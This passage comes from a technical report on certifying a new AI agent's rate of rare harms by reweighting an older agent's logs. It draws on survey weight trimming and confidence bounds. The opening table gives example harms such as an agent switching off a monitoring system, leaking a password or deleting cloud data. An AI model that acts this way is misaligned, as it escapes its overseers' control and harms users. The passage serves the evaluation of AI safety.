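| Deleting cloud data | 300 | 30 | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Overwriting a colleague's work | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 million |
| Sending a password to an outside service | 3 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Switching off a monitoring system | 0 (impossible) | 100 | Infinite | None |

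Counting harmful runs explains the pattern. The logs contain 300 deletions of cloud data, and the candidate would need ten million fresh runs to produce that many. They contain only three leaked passwords, which the candidate would produce in just 10,000 runs. A million logs meet the company's target of matching 30,000 fresh runs only if *A* is no more than about 33. A known type of harm can therefore become up to about 33 times more common before the logs fall below that target, provided the harmful trajectories otherwise stay the same.

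Old logs are thus most useful for confirming that a known problem has become rarer. They give poor estimates of a problem that has grown, and they can't detect one that the predecessor never had. This limits their value for certification, because developers usually train a new agent to avoid the old one's known failures, so the remaining worry is mostly about harms that have grown or are new. More logs from the same predecessor don't help with new harms, and *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a related estimator that weights single steps instead of whole runs.

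Researchers in other fields often use importance sampling for rare events because they can choose a process in which the event is common. The company can't make that choice because it only has logs from the old agent. Those logs are a good source of evidence about wrong deletions if the old agent often deleted the wrong files, but a very safe agent's logs would contain few wrong deletions to reweight.

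### When harmful runs are long

The table assumes that all harmful trajectories of one kind have the same weight. If their weights vary, *A* is higher than the ratio of the two harm rates, and it can be much higher when trajectories are long. Suppose the candidate deletes cloud data a tenth as often as the predecessor, but also words its messages slightly differently, with a squared ratio averaging 1.001 per token. Suppose the wording is also unrelated to whether it deletes. If the harm comes after 1,000 tokens, the per-decision estimator has an *A* of about 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27, so a million logs still match 3.7 million fresh runs. If the harm comes after 10,000 tokens, *A* is about 2,200, and a million logs match only about 460 fresh runs.

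Chatterjee and Diaconis have a second theorem for rare events, which Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, restate and apply to the design of better samplers. The relevant divergence is now that of the candidate's harmful runs from all of the predecessor's runs. Taking its exponential gives a required sample of

(1/*H*) × (the geometric mean of the weights over the candidate's harmful runs)

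Direct testing needs about 1/*H* runs, enough to expect one harmful case. The number of logs per fresh run is therefore the geometric mean of these weights, whereas the variance formula uses their ordinary average, *A*. The geometric mean is smaller unless the weights are all equal, because a few huge weights affect it less.

This version can require far fewer logs than the general theorem. Suppose the agents differ by 0.01 nats per token over runs of 10,000 tokens, so the general threshold is *e*¹⁰⁰ logs. Suppose also that the harmful runs all end within 200 tokens, because the agent deletes the wrong folder and its user stops it. If the agents differ by the same amount per token in those runs, the log weights of those runs average about 2 nats. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is then about 74,000 logs, well below the million the company has.

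Estimating the rate of a particular harm can also take far more logs than the overall divergence suggests. If the candidate behaves almost exactly like the predecessor but leaks passwords a thousand times as often, the overall divergence may be tiny, but the harmful runs still have weights of about 1,000. If the candidate leaks passwords in 1 in 10,000 runs, the predecessor did so in about 1 in ten million, so the company would need about ten million logs to expect one example.

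### When no weight looks extreme

The company can't rely on very large weights in the logs to reveal trouble, because a trajectory with a weight of 1,000 is a thousand times rarer in the logs than in the candidate's own work. If harmful runs of weight *w* make up a share *H* of the candidate's work, *n* logs contain *nH*/*w* of them on average. For a million logs and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 100/*w*. At a weight of 33, the company can expect about three examples and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a weight of 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one falls to about 10%.

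In that case the estimate is also likely to be too low. Li, Reimann and colleagues explain that a sample that is too small usually does not yet include the weights that carry most of the probability.

The estimated standard error can be small even when the estimate is far off. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to two agents that each make 100 yes-or-no choices per run. The predecessor chooses yes 50% of the time and the candidate 70%. A sample of 1,000 predecessor logs has about a 40% chance of containing no run with more than 65 yeses, although the candidate would exceed 65 in about 84% of its runs. In such a sample the weights average about 0.16 instead of 1, but the estimated standard error is about 0.06. If harm were equally common in every kind of run, the ordinary estimate would be about a sixth of the true rate.

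When Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this example with up to a million samples, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout but was a poor guide to the actual error. They also prove that, however different the two agents are, the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. The theorem's sample size is astronomically large, so the result is a reason to doubt the test in principle.

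They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over repeated samples. A share above some small threshold, such as 1%, means the sample is probably too small. This works much better in the yes-or-no example, but Chatterjee and Diaconis give a case where it fails. Suppose the predecessor can produce ten million different runs, all equally likely. The candidate produces one particular run half the time and divides the other half evenly among the rest. A million logs have a 90% chance of missing that run. If they do, every weight is 0.5, so the effective sample size is a full million and the largest weight is a millionth of the total, even though the logs contain nothing about half of the candidate's behaviour.

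The raw average weight would reveal this gap, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1. But if the missing run made up only 1 in 10,000 of the candidate's work, sampling error would hide the gap, as with the rare disk wipe. To rule out such a run, the company needs information beyond the weights in its sample, such as a proven upper limit on any possible weight.

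## What has survey sampling learned about extreme weights?

Survey statisticians faced the problem of extreme weights decades before anyone reweighted an agent's logs. Their samples never match the population exactly. A designer may interview one farmer in ten but only one city dweller in a thousand, and some groups answer the phone less often than others. Statisticians weight the responses to correct for the mismatch, but a few weights can grow so large that a handful of people determine the result.

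The standard correction for unequal chances of selection comes from Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who in 1952 weighted each sampled person by 1 divided by that person's probability of selection. Someone with a one-in-200 chance counts as 200 people, and the weighted sum estimates the population's total. The method requires everyone in the population to have a known chance of selection above zero, which is the survey version of overlap. The ordinary estimator for agents' logs has the same form, with the predecessor's runs as the sample. *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Chen, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) reviews later methods for making survey estimates less erratic.

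### Basu's elephants

In 1971 the statistician Debabrata Basu invented a story about a circus owner who needs the total weight of 50 elephants and has time to weigh only one. The owner wants to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random sampling, so they agree on a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4,900.

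The lottery picks Sambo. If he weighs 5 tonnes, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 5 × 100/99, or about 5.05 tonnes. If the lottery had picked Jumbo, the largest elephant, at 6 tonnes, the estimate would have been 6 × 4,900 = 29,400 tonnes. The estimator is unbiased because the rare enormous estimates offset the common tiny ones over many lotteries, but no single estimate is close to the herd's true weight. The software company has the same problem with the rare disk wipe.

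Jaroslav Hájek, commenting on Basu's essay, proposed a ratio. It divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights and multiplies by the known size of the population:

Hájek's total = *N* × Σ *dᵢyᵢ* / Σ *dᵢ*

Here *N* is the population size, *dᵢ* is a sampled unit's sampling weight and *yᵢ* is its measured value. With a sample of one elephant, the sampling weight cancels and the estimate is 50 times what that elephant weighs, which is 250 tonnes for Sambo or 300 for Jumbo. This supports the owner's plan. When used to estimate an average instead of a total, Hájek's ratio is the self-normalised estimator.

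Chen and colleagues explain that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator works well when the value being measured is roughly proportional to the probability of selection, and Hájek's ratio estimator works well when the two are unrelated. Sambo was 4,851 times as likely to be selected as any other elephant but weighed about the same, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator was a terrible choice.

In a contrasting example from the same review, 200 Texas schools were sampled with probability proportional to enrolment to estimate the average number of pupils per school receiving free lunches. The true average across all 7,171 schools was 325. Large schools have more such pupils, so the counts roughly followed the selection probabilities. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate was 321, with a 95% interval of 299 to 343. The Hájek estimate was 372, and its interval of 334 to 409 missed the true average. This was only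 one sample, but the result matches the theory.

### What unequal weights cost

The usual summary of the damage is Leslie Kish's design effect:

Design effect = 1 + CV²

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. When the weights are unrelated to the outcome, the design effect is the factor by which they inflate the variance of the estimate. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect, and the formula has the same form for agents' logs.

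Suppose a survey reaches 990 settled residents, each with a weight of 1, and 10 recent arrivals, each with a weight of 50 because interviewers found so few of them. The design effect is about 11.7, so the 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 85 equally weighted ones. The arrivals make up 1% of the sample but 34% of the total weight. Trimming their weights to 10 raises the effective sample size to about 597.

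Now suppose that 5% of residents and 30% of arrivals have no health insurance. The expected estimates are

Untrimmed: (990 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.30) / 1,490 = 13.4%

Capped at 10: (990 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.30) / 1,090 = 7.3%

If the original weights are right, 13.4% is the true rate. The untrimmed estimate has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, because a third of the estimate depends on ten people. The cap lowers the standard error to 1.5 points but introduces a bias of 6.1 points. The mean squared error combines the two by adding the variance to the square of the bias. Its square root, a measure of the typical error, rises from 4.9 to 6.3 points. A 95% interval around the trimmed estimate would run from about 4.4% to 10.2% and exclude the true rate, even though trimming makes the effective sample size seven times larger.

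A milder cap of about 33 would have reduced the typical error to 4.2 points. With ten times as many interviews in each group, the best cap would be about 48, barely below the original weight, because sampling error shrinks as the sample grows but the bias from a fixed cap doesn't.

### Five ways to choose a cap

In practice nobody knows the true rates, so survey offices use rules to trim extreme weights. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke list five of these rules in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*.

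The simplest rule caps weights at a multiple of the median weight, usually 3 or 4 times. The interquartile rule also accounts for the spread of the weights. It sets the cap at the median plus a few times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the weights a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list. *Developing survey weights to ensure representativeness in a national, matched cohort study*, which concerns children with Long Covid, used three times that range.

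The contribution-to-entropy rule limits how much any one weight can add to the sum of the squared weights:

1. Average the squared weights, multiply by a constant *c*, and take the square root. This is the cap.
2. Lower any weight above the cap to the cap, and spread the excess over the other weights.
3. Repeat with the new weights until none is above the cap.

Frank Potter's weight-distribution method treats a weight as extreme if it would be improbable under a fitted curve:

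1. Assume that the selection probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1. This implies a distribution for the weights.
2. Fit that distribution to the mean and variance of the actual weights.
3. Set the cap at the weight that only 1% of the fitted distribution exceeds.
4. Trim, spread the excess over the other weights, and repeat. Potter suggested ten rounds.

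None of these four rules uses the survey's answers. The fifth does. It tries many caps, estimates the mean squared error at each, and keeps the cap with the lowest. Potter's formula for the estimate is

(trimmed − untrimmed)² − Var(untrimmed) + 2 Cov(untrimmed, trimmed)

The squared gap between the two estimates contains sampling noise as well as bias, and the other terms correct for the noise. The method's weakness is that the gap depends on the same few heavily weighted cases that caused the problem. In the insurance example, there is a 15% chance that at most one of the ten arrivals is uninsured. The two groups would then appear to differ by at most five points instead of 25, and hard trimming would appear to add almost no bias.

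The table applies a single pass of each rule to the insurance example, without spreading the excess.

| Rule | Cap | Estimate of the uninsured rate |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | None | 13.4% |
| Lowest mean squared error, if the true rates were known | 33 | 11.3% |
| Contribution to entropy, with *c* = 10 | 16.1 | 8.5% |
| Weight distribution, 1% tail | 9.6 | 7.2% |
| 3.5 times the median | 3.5 | 5.9% |
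| Median plus four times the interquartile distance | 1 | 5.3% |

More than three-quarters of the weights are equal, so the interquartile distance is zero and the interquartile rule removes the weighting. Repeating a rule also changes its cap. The entropy cap settles at about 4.8, while Potter's cap keeps falling until an arrival is weighted barely more than a resident.

Real weights are usually smoother than this, but the rules still behave differently. Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts (small areas used for counting the population). The interquartile cap hardly changed from sample to sample. The entropy and weight-distribution caps rose with the largest weight, so the weights that most needed trimming raised their own cap.

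### Where the trimmed weight goes

After trimming, the weights no longer add up to the size of the population. The usual fix is to multiply every weight below the cap by the same factor to restore the total. In the insurance example with a cap of 10, this raises each resident's weight from 1 to 1.40. The effective sample size rises further, to about 752, but the estimate drops from 7.3% to 6.7% because the weight trimmed from the arrivals has gone to residents, who differ from them.

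Survey offices limit this damage in two ways. They trim weights separately within groups sampled at different rates, so that a weight made large on purpose does not count as an outlier. They also adjust the trimmed weights to match census figures or other outside totals, which restores each group's share of the population if the totals include that group. Some agencies trim more severely, cutting an influential respondent's weight to 1 and spreading the rest over other respondents. Chen and colleagues warn that this tends to cause large biases.

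### How the National Assessment trims

The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of American schoolchildren, and the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) publishes its weighting rules. The assessment used to apply the entropy rule with *c* = 10. It now trims weights in two stages. A school's weight can be at most three times what it would have been if the sampling list had shown the school's correct enrolment. A student's weight can be at most a set multiple of the median weight in the student's group.

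The multiple starts at 3.5, but staff raise it when it would affect too many students. NCES explains that in 2022 they raised it to 4.5 for private-school students taking mathematics and reading tests. NCES's *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2017 Assessment* gives 5.5 for the same kind of sample. Only 149 of about 826,000 students had their weights trimmed under the 2017 rules, and only 35 of about 483,700 in the main samples did under the 2022 rules.

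Trimming also complicates the margin of error. The assessment estimates its sampling error by recalculating the weights on 62 altered versions of the sample, but it reuses the original trimming factors each time. NCES says it does this because statisticians have not worked out how to repeat the trimming properly, and because trimming affects few cases. The second reason would no longer hold if a third of the weights needed trimming.

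### Does trimming help?

Trimming extreme weights often makes little difference to survey estimates. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues tested three trimming rules on 11 countries in an international survey of adult skills. No rule shifted a country's average numeracy score by as much as 0.1, on a scale where the averages were around 250 to 280, and standard errors changed by less than 5%. The survey's own rule caps weights at 3.5 times the median weight, multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so the cap rises when weights vary more. Even so, the survey's statisticians did not apply the rule in three countries, where weights varied so much that it would have trimmed a large share of them. The small changes therefore come from the countries where extreme weights mattered least.

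When trimming does matter, its value depends on how strongly the weights are related to the outcome. For three of the five characteristics that Potter and Zheng studied, the relationship was weak and trimming reduced the mean squared error. Where the relationship was stronger, trimming could increase both the variance and the overall error. In 23 simulated scenarios, Chen and colleagues similarly found that capping weights at three times their mean did well when outcome and weight were unrelated, but they concluded that such trimming seldom helps with outliers when the goal is to estimate an average.

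### Models instead of caps

Model-based methods use the survey's answers to set how much influence the heavily weighted cases have. Weight pooling, which Michael Elliott and Roderick Little developed in 2000, sorts the sample into groups by weight and allows neighbouring groups to be merged. Merging them all gives the unweighted estimate, and merging none gives the fully weighted one. Elliott later averaged the estimates from every possible way of merging, giving more influence to those that fit the data better. With only two groups, as in the insurance example, the choice is between 5.25% and 13.4%. If both were equally plausible under the model, the averaged estimate would be about 9.3%.

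Weight smoothing keeps the groups separate but pulls each group's rate towards the overall rate. In its simplest form,

Smoothed rate = λ × (the group's own rate) + (1 − λ) × (the overall unweighted rate)

λ = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²)

*n* is the number of people interviewed in the group, σ² is the variance between people within a group, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. A small group's estimate stays close to its own observed rate only if the true rates differ a lot between groups.

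The example assumes σ² is 0.05. If the true rates of groups typically differ from their average by ten percentage points, τ² is 0.01 and λ for the ten arrivals is 10/15. Their estimated rate falls from 30% to about 22%, and the population estimate is 10.6%. If groups typically differ by only two points, λ falls to 10/135 and the population estimate is 5.7%. Two groups provide very little information about τ, so the result would depend largely on what the analyst assumes about it. Elliott and Little found that simple smoothing models help most when weights and outcomes are weakly related, but smooth too much when the relationship is strong.

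In 2008, Jean-François Beaumont instead smoothed the weights themselves, replacing each one with a prediction from the survey's answers. If the only answer is a yes-or-no harm label, this doesn't change the estimate, because regressing the weights on that label gives every harmful log the average weight of the harmful logs, and their sum stays the same. The method could help the company only if it also used other facts about each run.

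The method that performed best in Chen and colleagues' simulations used a flexible curve to predict the outcome from the selection probability. On the Texas schools, its estimate was 323, with an interval of 300 to 347. The version they used also needs the selection probability of every unsampled school. A survey office can get these from its register, but no company has a register of all the runs its agents might produce.

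### One respondent in the 2016 election

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran Daybreak, a tracking poll that repeatedly questioned the same panel. It generally showed Donald Trump ahead while other national polls favoured Hillary Clinton. On 12 October, Nate Cohn reported in the New York Times that one panel member, a 19-year-old black Trump supporter in Illinois, was a surprisingly big part of the reason. According to figures quoted in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016), the man sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent, enough on his own to lift Trump's support among black voters into double digits. His weight was so large because the pollsters had weighted by very narrow groups, which left him representing many young black men almost alone.

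Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, replied that his team had deliberately left the weights untrimmed so that the sample would represent groups such as young people and African Americans. Removing the man would have moved the national estimate by less than one point. Kapteyn added that the published margins of error allowed for the weights and widened whenever someone with a large weight took part.

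When the man skipped a week, the margin of error among black voters could narrow even though the poll had no new information about young black men. Similarly, a margin computed from a company's logs can be misleadingly narrow when the runs that would carry the most weight are missing.

The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) also defended the poll, pointing to another heavily weighted young black man, who backed Clinton and raised her numbers when he answered. It reported a test of a different weight, which matched the panel to how people said they had voted in 2012. Dropping that weight generally shifted the result by one or two points, and three times in 14 weeks it turned a Trump lead into a Clinton lead.

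Gelman rejected Kapteyn's claim that the untrimmed estimate was unbiased, and he thought trimming was the wrong issue to argue about. He recommended multilevel regression with poststratification, which predicts how each group of voters will vote from characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age and education, then averages the predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the electorate. The man in Illinois would still influence the result, but the model would also use data from similar respondents. Gelman noted that even this method can't correct a panel with too many Trump supporters for its demographic make-up.

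The election suggested that the panel did have that problem. Trump lost the national vote by two points, but the poll had him winning it by three. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’ Here’s what you need to know* (2017), the pollsters' own analysis strongly suggested that they had sampled too many rural voters. Meijer's *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (2016) says the weights balanced sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, household size, income and the 2012 vote, but it doesn't list rural residence. The likely main cause of the five-point miss was therefore something the weights left out, while the famous respondent moved the estimate by less than a point. The company faces the same risk if the predecessor acted on information that the logs don't contain.

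### From respondents to trajectories

The company has one advantage over pollsters because it can calculate its weights from the two models' own probabilities, if the records are accurate. Pollsters have to infer their weights from who answers, since nobody knows the true probability that a 19-year-old in Illinois will join a panel.

A survey weight, like an agent's, is a product of factors, but it has only a few. A student's weight in the National Assessment combines the chance of selection with corrections for absent schools and students and an adjustment to match population totals. Staff limit some of these corrections. For example, they merge groups when matching population totals would more than double a weight or cut it by more than half. An agent's weight can have thousands of factors, with no such limits.

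Trimming rules designed for surveys therefore fail on long runs. In the earlier two-word example, the median weight after 10,000 tokens is about 0.007. A cap at 3.5 times the median would trim about 35% of the logs, compared with one student in 14,000 in the 2022 assessment. It would also lower the average weight from 1 to about 0.011, so if harm were equally common in every kind of run, the ordinary estimate would be about 1% of the true rate. Dividing by the average trimmed weight would hide that shortfall, but the result would mostly reflect runs that the candidate rarely produces.

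Pollsters can also check their bias against outside evidence. USC Schaeffer Center's *The woes of collecting public opinion* reports that the forecaster Nate Silver defended the Daybreak poll but assigned its results a six-point Republican bias. Silver could compare the poll with many others, and the election later gave the true result. The company has no such benchmark for the candidate's harm rate before release. It does know that the untrimmed weights should average 1, and it could measure some common behaviours, such as how often the candidate asks before acting, in a few thousand sandboxed runs. It could then match the logs to those figures, much as surveys match their samples to known totals. This would help with rare harms only if they were closely linked to the common behaviours.

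Whether trimming helps a survey depends on how strongly the weights are linked to the outcomes. That link is usually strongest for the harms that worry the company most, those that have become more common. In the earlier example, each leaked-password log has a weight of 100, so a cap of 10 would cut the estimate from 300 per million to 30, making the candidate look safer than it is. The same cap would not change the estimate for deleted cloud data, because those logs have weights of only 0.1.

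## When does a weighted estimate become a certificate?

A weighted estimate becomes a certificate when the company adds a margin large enough that the total would fall below the candidate's true harm rate in at most 5% of possible samples of logs. The margin has to cover harmful runs that happen to be missing from the logs, but the usual formulas calculate it only from the recorded runs.

### Why the usual margins fail

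The usual 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which reweights logs from a system that places adverts, gives two reasons why this bound can fail. The theorem does not hold if the weighted outcomes have infinite variance, and if their variance is finite but very large, the average may approach a bell curve too slowly to justify the bound.

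The leaked passwords from the earlier table show the second problem. Their true rate is 300 per million, and each has a weight of 100. A million logs contain three leaks on average, but there is a 20% chance of one or none. With one leak, the estimate and its standard error are both 100 per million, and the upper bound is about 265. With none, all three are zero. In both cases the bound is below the true rate, so a method that should fail 5% of the time fails 20% of the time.

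The bootstrap replaces the bell curve with resampling. It draws thousands of new samples from the logs, with replacement, and takes a high percentile of the resulting estimates as the upper bound. But resampling can't produce a kind of run that isn't in the logs. In the earlier case of harmful runs with a weight of 1,000, a million logs will probably contain none, and both methods then give an upper bound of zero.

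Published tests can make these methods look safer than they are for this purpose. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, drew samples from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and calculated 95% lower bounds on its average. The *t*-test, a version of the bell-curve method, failed less than 5% of the time in small samples, and an adjusted bootstrap failed about 5% of the time. But a sample that lacks the largest values underestimates the average, which makes a lower bound cautious and an upper bound too low.

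Thomas and colleagues call such methods "semi-safe" because they rest on an assumption that is false but reasonable. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, accept this assumption because bootstrap bounds can need about a tenth as much data as guaranteed ones. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies the bootstrap to a language-model health coach, with weights capped at 50. This approach may be good enough for comparing two versions of the coach, but it can't guarantee a limit on a rare harm.

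### A bound that allows for unseen runs

A concentration inequality gives a margin that is valid at any sample size, for any distribution within stated limits. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

True average ≥ sample average − *b* √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *b* is the largest value a single observation could take, assuming the smallest is zero. For reweighted logs, *b* depends on the largest possible weight, which can be very large.

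*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports a case in which Hoeffding's inequality gives a useless lower bound. A simulated car has to climb a hill within 20 steps, and each run gets a score between 0 and 1. Over 100,000 logged runs, the weighted scores averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316. The largest possible was about 2.5 billion, because the action with the most extreme ratio could recur at every step. Hoeffding's inequality depends on this maximum, so it gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a score that can't be negative.

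The remedy was to cap each weighted score at a value *c*. Lowering some of the values can only lower their average, so any lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The largest possible value is now *c*, which makes a sharper inequality usable:

True average ≥ capped average − √(2*V* ln(2/δ) / *n*) − 7*c* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1))

*V* is the sample variance of the capped values. A low cap removes too much of the average, while a high one inflates the last term. With a cap of about 100, the bound on the car's score was 0.154. The same inequality without a cap gave −129,703.

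Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which an agent chose between two classes of advert up to 20 times per user. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user. With two million of its logged runs, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that a new policy would average at least 0.077. With five million, the guarantee rose to 0.0803. The new policy's true average was about 0.086.

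This was a floor under something good, with 20 simple choices per run. The software company needs a ceiling on something bad.

### Trimming must err towards harm

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, point out that capping does not work for upper bounds. The capped average may be below the true average, so an upper bound on the capped average can still be below the true one.

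When the labels mark harm, the error makes the candidate look safe. Capping the leaked passwords' weights at 10, as in the earlier example, cuts the estimate from 300 per million to 30. The exact 95% upper limit for three logged leaks is 7.75, so the bound is 7.75 × 10, or about 78 per million. The company would certify a leak rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 3 in 10,000. Collecting more logs would make this worse, because the bound would approach 30 per million.

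The solution is to weight the harmless logs instead, as in the earlier example of the disk wipe. They estimate the candidate's safe mass, meaning the share of its runs that are harmless, and a lower bound on that share gives an upper bound on the harm rate:

Harm rate ≤ 1 − [lower bound on the average of min(*w*, *c*) × (1 − *h*)]

Capping a weight now lowers the safe mass and raises the bound on harm. In effect, the company counts whatever it trims as harmful, along with any action the predecessor never took. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the mirroring trick. Chandak and colleagues get the same result by subtracting the largest possible outcome before weighting and adding it back afterwards.

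A guarantee must treat unknown outcomes as harmful. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) studies certificates that a new policy is better than the old one. If the logs lack some of the new policy's actions, such a certificate is possible only if the new policy would still be better when every missing action is assigned the worst possible outcome.

The price of this caution comes from a simple identity:

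1 − average of *w*(1 − *h*) = average of *wh* + (1 − average of *w*)

The safe-mass estimate is therefore the ordinary harm estimate plus the amount by which the average weight falls below 1. That amount includes sampling error from every log, and when the harm is rare, this error can be far larger than the harm rate.

### Three ways to certify 1 in 10,000

A direct test needs about 30,000 runs without harm to certify, at 95% confidence, that the harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Old logs can support the same certificate in three ways, which have very different requirements.

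The cheapest way requires proof that no trajectory's weight can exceed some maximum, *M*. Let *q* be the predecessor's harm rate. Each harmful trajectory is at most *M* times as likely under the candidate, so the candidate's harm rate is at most *Mq*. If *n* logs contain no harm, *q* is at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, and so

Harm rate ≤ 3*M* / *n*

With *M* = 20, the company needs 600,000 clean logs, 20 times the number of runs in a direct test.

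The maximum weight must cover every trajectory the candidate could produce, so the company can't determine it from the logs. In the hill-climbing task, the largest observed weight was millions of times smaller than the largest possible one. For long text, if the same limit applied to every token, the weight of a 10,000-token run would be sure to stay below 20 only if no token's ratio could exceed 1.0003. Grouping actions into coarser categories can sometimes provide a usable maximum.

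The company's million logs contain a few hundred harmful runs, so the company can't use the rule for clean logs. It can instead use an upper-bound version of the inequality above, with *M* in place of *c* and the margins added to the estimate. Suppose 300 runs per million are harmful and each has a weight of 0.1, as with the deleted cloud data. The estimate is then 30 per million, and with *M* = 20 the company needs about 2.6 million logs to bring the bound below 100 per million. Most of the margin comes from the term containing *M*, which allows for unseen high-weight harms. Even with no harmful logs, this formula gives a bound of 8.6*M*/*n*, compared with 3*M*/*n* from the rule for clean logs.

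If the company can't prove a maximum, it can use the safe mass. Suppose the logs contain no harm and the cap is high enough to trim almost nothing. The main margin is then √(2*V* ln(2/δ) / *n*), where *V* is the variance of the weights. Setting this equal to 0.0001, with δ = 0.05, gives

*n* = 2*V* ln 40 / 0.0001² ≈ 740 million × *V*

The company needs about 740 million logs if the variance is 1, and 7.4 million if it is 0.01. The disk-cleaning agents, which made a single decision and had a variance of 0.05, would need about 37 million. With a million logs, the variance would have to stay below about 0.0014. In the two-word example, where the squared ratio averages 1.001 per token, the variance exceeds that limit at the second token.

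Even these figures are optimistic. With 740 million logs and a variance of 1, a completely harmless candidate would pass only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to raise its estimated harm rate as to lower it. The company would need about 1.9 billion logs to raise that chance to 95%.

The safe-mass method needs many logs because it has to measure a number close to 1 with an error of less than 0.0001. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, prove for a family of single-decision problems that a certifier given only the weighted acceptable outcomes needs a number of logs that grows with the inverse square of the permitted failure rate. With the full logs, the number grows only with the inverse of that rate. Both results assume that the candidate beats the permitted rate by a fixed fraction of it. At a permitted rate of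 1 in 10,000, the first certifier needs about 10,000 times as many logs as the second, ignoring constants. The paper also shows that a company which has kept only summaries of its acceptable outcomes can achieve the smaller requirement if it has also stored the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. The smaller requirement still depends on knowing the maximum weight.

The remaining method splits the candidate's behaviour at a cap on the weights. Below the cap, the company bounds the harm from its logs, using the cap as the maximum weight. Above it, the harm rate can't exceed the candidate's total probability of producing a trajectory with so high a weight. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* estimates that probability from the logs as 1 minus the average of the weights below the cap. The two parts add up to a safe-mass estimate, so this method needs just as many logs.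 However, the split does help the company see why an interval is wide. If most of the width comes from behaviour above the cap, the company needs different data. If it comes from sampling error, more logs of the same kind will help.

A less demanding version runs the candidate to measure how often its weights exceed the cap. Suppose the company sets the cap at 20 and splits the permitted harm and the permitted 5% error equally between the parts below and above the cap. Each part's share of the harm is 0.00005, and the 3 in the rule becomes ln 40, or about 3.7. For the part below the cap, the company needs 3.7 × 20 / 0.00005, or about 1.5 million, logs with no harm. For the part above, it needs 3.7 / 0.00005, or about 74,000, fresh runs whose weights all stay below the cap.

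That is more than twice as many fresh runs as a direct test needs, but nobody has to grade them, because a computer can calculate their weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating text with language models is cheap, while expert grading is expensive. The company can also let some runs exceed the cap, provided it grades those runs and finds no harm. In the two-word example with runs of 1,000 tokens, about 0.6% of the candidate's runs have weights above the cap of 20, so graders would read fewer than 500 of the 74,000. With runs of 10,000 tokens, about three-quarters exceed the cap, so a direct test would need less grading.

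This advantage is smaller for agents because each fresh run needs working tools as well as generated text. If a sandbox's tools respond unrealistically, the weights could also exceed the cap more or less often than they would with real tools.

The table compares the methods, assuming that graders find no harm.

| Method | Condition | Old logs | Fresh runs of the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | None | None | 30,000, all graded |
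| Known maximum | No weight can exceed 20 | 600,000 | None |
| Safe mass | Weights have a variance of 1 | 740 million | None |
| Safe mass | Weights have a variance of 0.01 | 7.4 million | None |
| Cap plus sampling | Cap fixed at 20 in advance | 1.5 million | 74,000, graded only above the cap |

### Can a better inequality reduce the cost?

Several bounds avoid the need for a maximum weight. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, require only that the weights have a finite variance. They wanted a penalty that would stop a controller from moving too far from its logged behaviour during training, and they derived it from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a value strays from its average. Applied to an upper bound on harm, it gives

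Harm rate ≤ estimate + √((1 − δ)(1 + *V*) / (δ*n*))

*V* is now the true variance of the weights. The company would have to establish it separately, because the variance in a sample can be far below the true value. The formula also doesn't account for how rare harm is. Even if the two agents were identical, so that *V* was zero, the company would need 19 / 0.0001², or 1.9 billion, logs.

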